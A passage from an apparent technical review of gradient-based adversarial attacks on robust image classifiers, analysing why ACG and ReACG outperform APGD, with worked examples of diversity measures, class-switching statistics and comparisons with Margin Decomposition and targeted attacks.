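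The larger gains on ImageNet fit the idea that ACG succeeds by changing classes, since a model with 1,000 classes offers more alternatives. But the ImageNet models also differ from the others in architecture, which may matter independently. Nine of the ten were transformers or a recent kind of convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, where every model has the same number of classes, ACG gained about 0.6 points on the two transformers and between 0.29 and 0.50 on the six ordinary wide residual networks. The dataset may matter as well, since ACG gained 0.52 points on the only wide residual network in the ImageNet group, slightly more than on any wide residual network in the CIFAR groups.

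ACG did worse than APGD only on three models by Bai and colleagues, each of which combines a ResNet-152 with a wide residual network. With the margin loss, ACG succeeded on 36 fewer images than APGD on the CIFAR-10 version, and on 94 and 19 fewer on the two CIFAR-100 versions. With the DLR loss, it did worse on two of the three models and better on the third by one image. Yamamura and colleagues don't explain why. An evaluator testing a combined model shouldn't assume ACG will be the stronger attack.

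Both comparisons come from the group that designed ACG. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, discuss ACG as related work but compare their own attack with PGD, APGD, FAB and Margin Decomposition instead. *AttackBench* (2024), a framework for comparing gradient-based attacks, warns that papers introducing an attack tend to use their own experimental setups, settings and numbers of passes through the model, which can favour the new method. The ACG comparisons avoid the most obvious of these problems because they gave both attacks the same loss, number of steps and number of runs, and used models from a public collection.

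### Other explanations for ACG's advantage

The benchmark compares ACG and APGD fairly, but it can't show why one is stronger, because ACG both reuses the previous search direction and drops APGD's momentum term. The step sizes may also differ, even though both attacks use the same rule to set them. If more of ACG's steps lower the loss, ACG will fail the rule's 75% condition more often and start its fine search earlier.

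At least three mechanisms could produce ACG's higher success rate. ACG might find errors by moving between wrong classes, as the diversity account proposes. It might move toward the same class as APGD but climb that class's surface more efficiently, as the conjugate gradient method was designed to do on narrow ridges. Or it might benefit from the absence of averaging. For a linear classifier, the best perturbation puts every pixel value that matters at an edge of its range, and ACG's early steps go straight to such points while APGD's often stop short of them. In the last two cases, ACG could outperform APGD without ever changing class.

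These mechanisms can also occur together. A run that crosses the perturbation set in large jumps will probably encounter more wrong classes, even if the jumps help for some other reason. More class changes under ACG would therefore make the diversity account more plausible but wouldn't prove it. Proving it would require an experiment that alters how often an attack changes class without changing the rest of its update rule.

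In these benchmarks, the strongest hint that the choice of class matters comes from the model by Ding and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was about 50% under untargeted APGD with cross-entropy, the DLR loss or the margin loss, so the choice of loss was probably not what limited the attack. Croce and Hein found that targeted APGD lowered the figure to 41.74%. ACG lowered it to 44.23% without being given target classes, which is about 70% of the reduction that targeted APGD achieved.

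Misleading gradients probably don't explain this case. Of the six CIFAR-10 models on which targeting lowered accuracy by more than six points, this was the only one whose published accuracy had not collapsed under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack was also weaker than every gradient-based attack, leaving the model with 55.53% accuracy. Most likely, APGD used many of its runs on classes it couldn't reach, while ACG often moved to other classes. But this is one model of 64, and the gain was about a twelfth as large on most of the rest.

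## Measurements of diversity during attacks

ACG was designed to search more diversely than APGD, but its higher success rate doesn't show that it does. Yamamura and colleagues therefore recorded which wrong classes each attack moved toward and how widely its search points were spread in the perturbation set. Researchers use several measures of diversity, which can rank the same searches differently.

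### Logit distances and class counts

Pairwise logit distance is the average distance between the logit vectors at every two points in a collection. For $n$ points it is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left\| z(x_i) - z(x_j) \right\|_2.$$

Tashiro and colleagues used the distance between logits to show that ODI's starting points differ far more in their outputs than points chosen with uniform noise. But part of this distance can come from raising every logit by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting the true-class logit from the others before measuring would remove this effect. Distances are also hard to compare between models, because multiplying all of a model's logits by ten multiplies the distances by ten without changing any predicted class. And even when the starting points are far apart, the runs may all move toward the same class.

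Counting classes avoids the problems of shift and scale. Let $c^{(k)}$ be the leading wrong class after step $k$ of an attack with $N$ steps. The number of switches is the number of steps at which this class changes. Yamamura and colleagues later added a count of the distinct leading wrong classes in a run:

$$\#\mathrm{CTC} = \left| \{ c^{(1)}, c^{(2)}, \dots, c^{(N)} \} \right|.$$

These four invented runs of six steps show how the counts differ:

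| Leading wrong class after each step | Switches | #CTC |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dog, dog, dog, dog, dog | 0 | 1 |
| dog, truck, dog, truck, dog, truck | 5 | 2 |
| dog, dog, truck, truck, ship, ship | 2 | 3 |
| dog, dog, dog, truck, dog, dog | 2 | 2 |

The run that alternates between dog and truck has the most switches, but the run that goes on to ship covers the most classes. If ship is the only reachable class, only that run has much chance of finding the error. An attack can therefore have a high average number of switches by alternating between two classes.

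#CTC has the opposite limitation, since it ignores how long the attack pursued each class. In the last row, truck led for a single step, which is rarely enough to find an error, yet it counts as much as a class pursued for half the run. Both counts also treat a switch between two nearly equal logits like a switch to a class that was far behind. The definition of #CTC starts at step 1, so a class that led only at the starting point doesn't count at all.

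### Step lengths and the Diversity Index

Yamamura and colleagues, who designed ACG, also measured movement in input space. The distance between successive search points was larger under ACG than under APGD. They then compared how much of each attack's movement the projection cancelled. For APGD, they measured this as the distance from the provisional point to its projection, divided by the distance the attack actually moved. The ratio was higher for APGD than for ACG, and they concluded that the projection often returned APGD to a point close to its previous one.

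The ratio is high both when an attack has found the best point and when it is stuck at a poor one. On a linear model, for example, the projection should cancel every further step once the attack has reached the best point for its class.

Long steps don't guarantee a wide search either, because an attack can jump back and forth between two small regions. Yamamura and colleagues wanted a measure that would distinguish this from real exploration. They borrowed two terms from research on general-purpose search methods: diversification, which means exploring new regions, and intensification, which means refining the search near a good point. Their Diversity Index (DI) is meant to be high during diversification and low when the search points form clusters. It is calculated as follows:

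1. Take the ten most recent search points.
2. Choose a distance $\theta$ and link every two points that are at most $\theta$ apart.
3. For each point, list the points linked to it, called its neighbours. Compute the share of pairs of neighbours that are also linked to each other.
4. Average these shares over the points. The result, $C(\theta)$, is the clustering coefficient of the whole network of links.
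5. Subtract it from one to get $h(\theta) = 1 - C(\theta)$.
6. Average $h$ over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to $M$, the greatest distance between any two images in the perturbation set:

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{1}{M} \int_0^M h(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, $M$ is about 3.48 if no pixel value is close to 0 or 1.

When points form tight groups, a point's neighbours are usually close to one another, so the clustering coefficient is near one for most values of $\theta$ and the index is low. When points are spread along a path, the neighbours on either side of a point are often too far apart to be linked, which raises the index.

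Take three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2, with $M = 4$:

| $\theta$ | Links | $C(\theta)$ | $h(\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| From 1 to 2 | 0 with 1, 1 with 2 | 0 | 1 |
| From 2 to 4 | All three pairs | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the point at 1 has two neighbours, which are not linked to each other. So $h$ equals 1 across a quarter of the range and 0 elsewhere, and the index is 0.25.

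This calculation depends on how points with fewer than two neighbours are treated. Such a point has no pairs of neighbours, so its share is zero divided by zero. Kaiser (2008), in *Mean clustering coefficients*, notes that researchers usually set this share to 0, though some set it to 1, and proposes leaving such points out of the average. The table excludes these points and treats a network with no links as fully clustered. Setting the undefined shares to 1 would lower the index from 0.25 to 1/12, and setting them to 0 would raise it to 0.5.

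Yamamura and colleagues state that the coefficient is 1 whenever the network consists of separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. A single point and a linked pair both count as such groups, so setting the undefined values to 0 would contradict this statement. The formula in their conference slides doesn't show which of the other two conventions applies.

Leaving out the undefined points can change which of two networks looks more clustered. When Kaiser compared 43 networks of chemical reactions in living cells, leaving them out reversed the order in 58% of the 903 possible pairs. Networks with few links were the most affected. A network of ten search points has few links when $\theta$ is small, so anyone comparing index values from two programs should check that both handle undefined points the same way.

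### Widely spread points with a low score

With three points, the index has a simple form. If $a \le b \le c$ are the three distances between them, $h$ is one only while $\theta$ lies between $b$ and $c$, so

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{c - b}{M}.$$

The table applies this to five sets of points, again with $M = 4$:

| Points | Distances | DI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 on a line | 1, 1, 2 | 0.25 |
| 0, 2 and 4 on a line | 2, 2, 4 | 0.5 |
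| 0, 0.1 and 2 on a line | 0.1, 1.9, 2 | 0.025 |
| Triangle with sides of 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| Triangle with sides of 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |

The index works as intended in the first three rows. An attack that visits 0, then 2, then 0.1 takes longer steps than one that visits 0, 1 and 2, but its index is a tenth as high because two of its three points are close together.

The last two rows show a serious flaw in the index. It is zero whenever all points are the same distance apart, however large that distance is. In that case $\theta$ links either none of the points or all of them, and the coefficient is 1 either way. The same holds for ten points.

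This matters for images because random points in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost equally far apart. Suppose an attacker draws ten images independently and uniformly from the perturbation set of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. Nearly all the distances between them will fall between about 0.40 and 0.42 of $M$. Only in that narrow range can $h$ be above zero, so the index can't be much more than 0.02. Most people would call these ten images very diverse, but they score almost the same as ten copies of one image. (If the undefined values were set to 0, equally spaced points would score their distance divided by $M$, and the random images would score about 0.4.)

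A low index can therefore mean either that the points are clustered or that they are scattered without a pattern. The distances between the points are needed to tell which. APGD had a lower index than ACG and also took shorter steps, which supports the authors' interpretation.

The index also depends on the step size. Halving all the distances between the points halves the index, because $M$ stays the same. If an attack halves its step size during the search, the index will usually fall even if the shape of the search doesn't change.

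### The Diversity Index of ACG and APGD

Yamamura and colleagues tracked the average index on three models, one for each dataset. ACG's index was higher than APGD's during the search, especially while the step size was large. APGD's index was low from the early steps on. According to the slides, both attacks moved from diversification to intensification, but ACG was better at diversifying and APGD at intensifying.

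For each dataset, the model was chosen because ACG's and APGD's success rates differed most on it. These models are useful for studying a large difference, but they can't show whether the diversity index predicts success. Testing that would require checking whether ACG's advantage over APGD is smaller on models where their indices are closer.

A higher index also isn't always better. *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the group, describes diversification as quickly finding many different local maxima and intensification as converging quickly on a nearby one. It links strong attacks to a balance between the two. An attack that kept making large jumps might come close to many errors without taking the small steps needed to reach one.

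A more basic limitation of the index as evidence about output diversity is that it is calculated only from images, not logits. Two searches with the same points would get the same score even if the models they attacked responded to those points quite differently. A search can also have a high index while moving toward a single class, such as dog, from beginning to end.

### How often the leading wrong class changed

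The class counts address output diversity directly. On CIFAR-10, with the margin loss, Yamamura and colleagues found a very large difference between the attacks:

| | APGD | ACG |
|---|---|---|
| Images whose leading wrong class changed at least once | 1.36% | 42.47% |
| Average number of switches per image | 0.02 | 2.14 |

APGD almost always kept the class it started with. ACG changed class on 42.47% of images and averaged about five switches on each of those (2.14 switches per image overall, divided by 0.4247).

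These averages don't show how many different classes ACG tried on those images, since five switches could involve six classes or only two. #CTC can distinguish these cases, and Yamamura and colleagues used it in 2024 to compare ACG with its successor, ReACG.

On the remaining 57.53% of images, the top-scoring wrong class never changed during the search, even though ACG took long steps. Distance in input space is therefore a poor substitute for class counts.

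The two attacks also progressed differently. On the model by Ding and colleagues, where ACG had its largest advantage, APGD's success rate rose quickly and almost levelled off early in the search, while ACG's was still rising at the end. Other models showed the same trend. We would expect this if APGD soon ran out of errors to find in its one class while ACG went on to find errors in others, but an attack that converged more slowly could produce a similar curve.

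### Which class each attack ended with

Yamamura and colleagues compared the final leading wrong class under the two attacks to see how class changes relate to success. They grouped the images by which attack succeeded and reported the percentage of each group for which the final classes differed. The overall success rates match the five-run averages for the 42 CIFAR-10 models in their benchmark, so the table appears to cover all of those models. The last two columns give the percentages as numbers of images in a 10,000-image test set.

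| APGD | ACG | Share of images | Final classes differ | Images with same class | Images with different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 42.27% | 6.18% | 3,966 | 261 |
| Success | Failure | 0.06% | 11.96% | 5 | 1 |
| Failure | Success | 0.68% | 96.14% | 3 | 65 |
| Failure | Failure | 56.99% | 6.05% | 5,354 | 345 |

At the end of their runs, ACG and APGD were moving toward different classes on only about 6% of the images where both succeeded or both failed, but on 96.14% of the images where only ACG succeeded.

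The success rates equal 100% minus robust accuracy, so they seem to include images that the model misclassified before any attack. A robust CIFAR-10 model typically misclassifies about one unattacked image in eight. The two attacks may have produced the same final class on all of those images, which would make the 6.18% too low for the images that needed an attack. Even then, the figure for the images that needed an attack would be only about 9%.

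ACG's whole net gain over APGD came from images on which the two attacks ended with different classes. Among 10,000 images, there were about three on which both ended with the same class and only ACG succeeded, and about five on which both ended with the same class and only APGD succeeded. If ACG's advantage came mainly from climbing the same class's surface more efficiently, the first count should have been much higher. The counts also agree with the slides' description of APGD as the better attack at intensification.

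This is fairly strong evidence against efficient climbing as the main explanation, at least on CIFAR-10. However, a longer or better-tuned APGD run might have reached the class it was moving toward on the other 65 images. ACG's change of class may also have been a by-product of its large jumps rather than the reason it succeeded.

### Why more switching need not mean more success

ACG changed class on 42.47% of images, but it succeeded where APGD failed on only 0.68%. The last column of the table adds up to about 672 images in 10,000, or 6.7%, on which the two attacks ended with different classes. ACG therefore finished with the same class as APGD on at least 84% of the images where it switched. It must often have tried another class and then returned, perhaps because it goes back to its best point whenever it halves its step size.

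ACG rarely broke an image that APGD couldn't unless it ended with a different class from APGD, and even then it usually failed. The final classes differed on about 410 of the images that APGD failed to break, and ACG broke 65 of these, or 16%. When the final classes were the same, ACG broke about 0.05% of the images on which APGD failed. Presumably, most robust images couldn't be pushed into the other classes either.

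The difference between the 16% and the 0.05% can't be attributed to changing class, because the images in the two groups probably differ. When two wrong classes have similar logits on an image, an attack has more opportunities to switch between them, and the image may also be easier to misclassify.

The difference between the attacks also rests on only 0.68% of images, or about 2,900 successes across 42 models with 10,000 images each. That is enough successes that chance isn't the main problem, but they are not independent, because the same test images recur across models. They are also unevenly distributed, with one model, by Ding and colleagues, accounting for at least 610 of them, more than a fifth of the total.

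## Experiments that change diversity deliberately

ACG changes class more often than APGD and succeeds on more images, but its long jumps could cause both. Testing whether diversity matters requires changing how widely an attack searches and checking whether its success rate changes too. Yamamura and colleagues ran two such experiments on ACG, and in 2024 they built a successor meant to search even more widely.

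### Conjugate directions early or late

The switching experiment ran hybrids of APGD and ACG against Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. Each hybrid followed one attack's search direction until the step size fell to a set value, then followed the other's until the end. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, so a hybrid that switches at $\epsilon$ uses its first direction only while the steps are largest, which can be as few as 22 of the 100 steps. The table gives success rates over five runs. APGD alone scored 49.67% and ACG alone 55.77%.

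| Step size at the switch | Gradient first, then conjugate | Conjugate first, then gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 50.85% | 55.77% |
| $\epsilon/2$ | 49.70% | 55.84% |
| $\epsilon/4$ | 49.66% | 55.80% |
| $\epsilon/8$ | 49.66% | 55.80% |
| $\epsilon/16$ | 49.67% | 55.78% |

Using conjugate directions only in the first phase was enough to produce ACG's whole gain of 6.10 points. Hybrids that left them out of that phase achieved at most a fifth of the gain, and almost none if they switched at $\epsilon/2$ or later. The best hybrid fooled the classifier on seven more images than ACG did, which fits the earlier evidence that APGD is better at refining a search near a good point.

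These results suggest that ACG's large early steps determine which region the attack ends up refining, and often which wrong class it reaches. If ACG instead succeeded by climbing a single class's surface more efficiently, conjugate directions should also have helped when the steps were small, and they didn't.

The Diversity Index followed a similar pattern, rising when a hybrid switched to conjugate directions early and falling when one switched away from them early. Late switches had little effect. But Yamamura and colleagues didn't report which wrong classes the hybrids moved toward, and changing the direction also changes how far each step goes. The experiment therefore shows when conjugate directions matter, but not that they matter because they lead to a greater variety of classes.

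It also used only one model, on which ACG's advantage is about twelve times its usual size. The early phase may be just as important on ordinary models, but nobody has published the same test on one.

### Forbidding negative coefficients

The other experiment changed the coefficient $\beta$, which sets how much of the old search direction ACG reuses. Convergence proofs for conjugate gradient methods often assume that $\beta$ is never negative, and some programs replace negative values with zero. ACG allows negative values, so Yamamura and colleagues tested a variant, ACG+, that rules them out.

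A small example shows what a negative coefficient can do (the numbers are invented). Suppose the last step followed the gradient (1, 1) and moved two pixel values to the upper edge of their range. The gradient there is (4, 2), so the gradient difference is (−3, −1) and

$$\beta = \frac{14}{-4} = -3.5, \qquad s = (4, 2) - 3.5 \times (1, 1) = (0.5, -1.5).$$

ACG leaves the first value unchanged and moves the second to the lower edge. ACG+ sets $\beta$ to zero and follows the gradient, which pushes both values further up. The projection cancels this step, so the search does not move.

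| CIFAR-10 model | APGD | ACG+ | ACG | Steps where ACG+ used zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 49.67% | 50.68% | 55.77% | 40.59% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 39.59% | 39.51% | 40.03% | 30.41% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 42.91% | 42.88% | 43.15% | 38.57% |

ACG+ lost all of ACG's advantage over APGD on two models and 83% of it on the third, a model by Ding and colleagues. Yamamura and colleagues write that ACG+ had no higher success rate than APGD, but on the third model it successfully attacked 101 more images. ACG+ also had a lower Diversity Index than ACG, as the diversity account would predict.

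ACG+ also helps to rule out the explanation that ACG outperformed APGD simply because it drops the momentum term. ACG+ has no momentum term either, yet it did about as well as APGD on the two ordinary models. On the third model, dropping momentum can account for about one of the 6.10 points.

However, ACG+ replaces ACG's search direction on at least 30% of steps, so it might do worse because the replacement steps are poor in some way other than diversity. In a comparison of seven published formulas for $\beta$ on the same three models, the Hestenes–Stiefel formula, which ACG uses, was the only one that beat APGD on both ordinary models. The Fletcher–Reeves formula, which is never negative, did worse than APGD on all three. Two others that can be negative beat APGD by two to three points on the model by Ding and colleagues, but fell one to four images short of it on the ordinary models. Yamamura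 and colleagues reported only success rates for the seven formulas, not the Diversity Index, so the comparison doesn't show whether the more diverse versions were also more successful.

ACG lost to APGD on only one of 64 models, a CIFAR-100 network by Addepalli and colleagues. On that model, ACG's diversity index was lower than on two comparison models, and APGD's was higher. This is consistent with a link between the index and attack success, but it is an observation about one model, made without deliberately changing diversity.

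### When the coefficient is too large

In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues proposed that longer moves between consecutive search points would lead an attack to a greater number of wrong classes. They noticed that ACG's coefficient sometimes prevented such moves. The coefficient's absolute value, averaged over 10,000 images, was below 10 at several steps but reached about 500 at others.

The new direction is the gradient plus $\beta$ times the old direction. If the old direction is (2, 1) and the gradient is (−3, 5), then $\beta = 1$ gives (−1, 6), and the first pixel value changes course. With $\beta = 500$ the result is (997, 505), which has the same signs as the old direction. ACG uses only the signs, so it repeats its last step. If that step already took every pixel value to an edge, the repeat goes nowhere. (A large negative coefficient would instead reverse the whole step.)

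Rescaling-ACG, or ReACG, checks for this problem at each step by comparing the coefficient with the average ratio of the gradient to the old direction:

$$\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left| \frac{g_i^{(k)}}{s_i^{(k-1)}} \right| < \left| \beta^{(k)} \right|.$$

When this holds, the old direction outweighs the gradient for a typical pixel value. ReACG then computes a second coefficient from gradients scaled to length 1, $\tilde g = g / \|g\|_2$:

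$$\tilde\beta^{(k)} = \frac{-\langle \tilde g^{(k)}, \tilde y^{(k-1)} \rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)}, \tilde y^{(k-1)} \rangle}, \qquad \tilde y^{(k-1)} = \tilde g^{(k-1)} - \tilde g^{(k)}.$$

ReACG uses $\tilde\beta$ only if its absolute value is smaller than that of $\beta$. If two consecutive gradients both have length $c$, then $\tilde\beta = \beta / c$, so the coefficient shrinks when the gradients are longer than 1. This makes ReACG sensitive to the scale of the logits. With the margin loss, multiplying all of a model's logits by ten doesn't change ACG's search but can change ReACG's.

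ReACG also takes more steps before it can halve its step size. In a 100-step run, its checkpoints come after about 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94 steps, while ACG's first comes after 22. Yamamura and colleagues chose this schedule with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings by trial and error. They ran 100 trials on each of five CIFAR-10 models, aiming for low robust accuracy and a high margin loss.

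### Results on 30 models

Rescaling reduced the coefficient's absolute value and lengthened the moves between search points, as intended. ReACG, which also uses the new checkpoints, had fewer images than ACG on which a single wrong class led throughout (#CTC = 1) and more on which at least three classes took the lead. Its maximum #CTC for any image was also higher.

In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues compared APGD, ACG and ReACG on 30 newer models, again running each attack once for 100 steps. Gains are percentage-point reductions in robust accuracy.

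| Dataset | Margin loss: ReACG best of the three | Margin loss: median gain over ACG | DLR loss: ReACG best of the three | DLR loss: median gain over ACG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 10 models | 0.08 | 9 of 10 models | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 of 10 | 0.09 | 9 of 10 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet | 10 of 10 | 0.20 | 10 of 10 | 0.24 |

The paper reports that ReACG outperformed the other attacks on more than 90% of the models. This is correct for the DLR loss, with which ReACG beat both APGD and ACG on 28 of 30 models (93%). With the margin loss, the paper's results table shows that it beat both on 25 (83%). The 90% comes from counting each comparison separately, since ReACG beat APGD on 27 models and ACG on a different set of 27.

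The paper reports a typical gain over ACG of about 0.1 to 0.4 points. With the margin loss, ten of the 27 gains were smaller than 0.1 points, which is fewer than ten images each. The direction of the difference is still consistent, and ACG was the best of the three on only two models, by three images each.

ReACG did best on every ImageNet model tested, which fits the diversity account, and Yamamura and colleagues cite it as support. But the ImageNet models differ from those for the other datasets in architecture as well as number of classes, a problem that also applies to ACG's larger gains on ImageNet. The paper doesn't compare gains with class counts model by model.

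### Separating the two changes

ReACG combines a new coefficient with new checkpoints, so Yamamura and colleagues also tested each change alone on nine models. The table shows how many more images each version attacked successfully than ACG did with the margin loss. The test sets have 10,000 images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet.

| Model | New coefficient only | New checkpoints only | Both (ReACG) |
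|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues | 0 | −2 | +6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | +3 | +2 | +8 |
| CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues | −5 | −26 | −32 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues, larger network | +3 | +13 | +8 |
| CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues | −3 | +5 | −3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues, smaller network | +2 | +5 | +9 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | +5 | +2 | +5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | +5 | +6 | +9 |
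| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | +4 | +3 | +5 |

Across the five CIFAR models other than the one by Bai and colleagues, the new checkpoints alone broke 23 more images than ACG, and the new coefficient alone broke five more. Most of ReACG's small gain on CIFAR with this loss therefore seems to come from the checkpoints. That weakens the case for diversity, because Optuna selected the checkpoints for attack success. They might help by making the attack visit more classes, or just by giving it more time with large steps. The published class counts don't show which, because they cover only ACG and the complete ReACG.

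This objection applies less to the ImageNet results, because the tuning used only CIFAR-10 models and the new coefficient by itself improved the attack on all three ImageNet models. But the gains are only four or five images per model.

### Cases where wider search does worse

Longer runs suggest that greater diversity does not always help. Yamamura and colleagues compared ReACG with the less diverse ACG in runs of 50 to 1,000 steps. On ImageNet models, ReACG was stronger at every length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was stronger up to about 200 steps, but ACG overtook it at 400 and above.

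One possible reason is that a long ACG run already has time to explore, so ReACG's extra exploration only takes time away from refinement. In a 400-step run, ReACG keeps its largest step size for at least 172 steps and ACG for at least 88. CIFAR-100 shows the same reversal with 100 classes, so having too few alternative classes can't fully explain it. ReACG kept its lead when both attacks used several random restarts, so an evaluator with a lot of compute for CIFAR models could either restart ReACG many times or run ACG for longer.

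The three combined models by Bai and colleagues, on which ACG did worse than APGD, are a clearer exception. With the margin loss, ReACG also did worse than APGD on all three, though on one by a single image. On the CIFAR-10 version, robust accuracy was 69.42% under APGD, 69.78% under ACG and 70.10% under ReACG, the reverse of the usual order. With the DLR loss, ReACG did worse on two of the three. Its different search still broke some images on these models that APGD missed, even though it broke fewer overall.

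### Imbalanced gradients as a rival explanation

An attack can also fail because the gradients of the two parts of the margin loss point in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in which one part's gradient is so much larger that it moves the attack in the wrong direction. This can happen even when there is only one wrong class, so it offers an explanation of failed attacks that doesn't involve the choice of class.

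Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and the attacker may shift its single input by up to 2 in either direction (the numbers are invented):

| Shift $\delta$ | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit (true class) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Dog logit | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Margin | +0.25 | −1.25 | −1 | −0.75 | −2.25 |

The logits change linearly between the listed points. At the original input, a small shift to the right lowers the cat logit faster than the dog logit, so the margin rises and the attack moves right until it gets stuck at 0.5. The only error is at the far left. An attack that ignored the cat logit and raised the dog logit would find it.

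Ma and colleagues built the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack for such cases. Each run has two stages:

1. For 20 steps, climb only one part of the loss. Successive restarts alternate between raising the highest wrong-class logit and lowering the true-class logit.
2. For 80 steps, climb the full margin loss from the point reached.

Both stages start with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and gradually reduce it to zero. On Adv-Interp, a CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 73.05% under PGD and 45.07% under MD.

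Restarts helped PGD little on such models. On 1,000 test images, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered Adv-Interp's accuracy only to 70.70%. Adding momentum to the attack made it slightly weaker on three of the four most affected defences.

The usual checks for misleading gradients don't detect the problem either. On those four defences, a gradient-free attack did worse than PGD, and testing 100,000 random samples around each image revealed no errors that PGD had missed. The model by Ding and colleagues could therefore still have imbalanced gradients, even though Square Attack is weak against it.

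That model does appear to be affected. Ma and colleagues count its training method, MMA, among the six of 17 defences on which MD lowered robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best earlier untargeted attack. However, their table of untargeted results seems to have swapped the MMA row with another defence's. It lists MMA's accuracy on unaltered images as 84.48%, while their other tables and Yamamura and colleagues give 84.36%. In the row that lists 84.36%, the best earlier attack left robust accuracy at 46.90% and MD left it at 44.94%, a difference of 1.96 points, just under the threshold. The difference was much larger between MD and PGD on the margin loss, which left 51.34%.

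ACG left 44.23% on this model, close to MD's result. On this model, which was used in the switching experiment and on which ACG made its largest gain, an attack can therefore succeed by rebalancing the gradient. ACG might do this incidentally when it moves against the gradient.

Comparing MD with targeted attacks suggests how much each problem matters. MultiTargeted varies which wrong class it targets but keeps both parts of the margin loss, so it should help less when imbalance is the main obstacle. Ma and colleagues also combined the two methods by running MD once for each wrong class. The table gives robust accuracy.

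| Defence | PGD, margin loss | MultiTargeted | MD | MD for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.12% | 66.30% | 45.07% | 37.54% |
| Bilateral | 61.50% | 57.51% | 39.39% | 37.03% |
| MMA (Ding and colleagues) | 51.34% | 42.74% | 44.94% | 41.45% |
| TRADES | 55.07% | 52.61% | 52.74% | 52.51% |

On Adv-Interp and Bilateral, MD helped far more than targeting did, so imbalance was probably the main problem. On MMA, the model by Ding and colleagues, targeting helped more. Targeting each class lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding MD lowered it by only another 1.3. The comparison favours MultiTargeted somewhat because it used 100 steps for every class, but extra steps alone seldom help PGD this much. So on MMA, the choice of class seems to matter at least as much as imbalance.

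The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because MMA training could produce both problems. It moves each training image just across the nearest class boundary, then trains the model to push that boundary away. Ma and colleagues argue that this eventually makes all the wrong classes about equally distant, which weakens their gradients and leaves the true-class gradient dominant. But if several wrong classes are equally distant, an attack can also switch between them easily and has little basis for choosing one at the start.

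MD may also work partly by changing which wrong class leads. Lowering only the true-class logit favours no particular wrong class, and steps of $2\epsilon$ can move the search far. Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps made MD stronger against four defences. Nobody has reported how often the leading wrong class changes during the attack.

### Varying the classes alone

The cleanest test of the diversity account would keep ACG's update rule and step sizes but prevent it from changing its target class. The attack would choose the leading wrong class $t$ at the start of each run and maximize $z_t - z_y$ throughout. If ACG then lost its advantage over APGD, that advantage would depend on changing class. Any advantage that remained would have to come from better search within a class. No published study appears to have run this test.

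The closest experiment adds random noise to the logits. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* introduced Jitter, a loss designed to make untargeted attacks reach more classes. It compared APGD using Jitter with APGD using the DLR loss and APGD using a loss without the noise. The test again used the model by Ding and colleagues, and Jitter outperformed both alternatives by more than three percentage points.

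For each loss, the study recorded which wrong classes the attack produced at least once for images of each true class. Jitter produced considerably more pairs of true and wrong classes. With the DLR loss, the attack never succeeded on images of cars or trucks, and the study attributes the difference in success rate to this gap.

Here the count of classes is partly a consequence of success, because any attack that breaks hundreds of additional images will probably produce some new combinations, whatever made it succeed. Noise can also help a search escape a poor local maximum without any change of class. The result is therefore consistent with a benefit from diversity, but it doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement.

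Targeted attacks give more direct control over the classes, but only between runs. Gowal and colleagues came closest to changing only the targets when they compared attacks with equal numbers of steps and found that separate targets helped on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues found a gain from targeting nine classes instead of three, but this is harder to interpret because the attack also had up to three times as many runs.

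The MALT attack by Melamed and colleagues outperformed AutoAttack with the same number of target classes, nine, but chose them differently. An attack can therefore improve by choosing better classes without targeting more of them, and a higher #CTC helps only if the attack can reach one of the added classes.

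## Ensembles that vary losses, targets and methods

Many strong attacks now combine different losses, search directions or algorithms, and only some of them also target specific classes. If an attack that varies only its loss can do as well as one that targets several classes separately, then either the variety of classes matters less than it seemed, or varying the loss is another way to reach new classes.

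### Several directions, losses and targets in one attack

Most white-box attacks use restarts to find different local maxima, but experiments by Yamamura and colleagues, published in 2024, suggested that restarts are not very good at this. Their alternative uses several search directions and loss functions. The complete attack, Efficient Diversified Attack, also uses several target classes, which made the search more diverse still. It outperformed recent attacks on 36 of 41 robust convolutional networks (about 88%) and on all ten networks in a more advanced group that included transformers.

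Those counts are for the whole attack, so they don't show how much the targets, losses and directions each contributed. The finding about restarts is easier to check against other work. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, ran APGD with cross-entropy on 12 CIFAR-10 models. Five runs broke only 11 to 27 more images than one run. A single run of their attack, which increases eight losses together, broke 183 to 348 more images than a single run with cross-entropy.

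### Switching losses during a run

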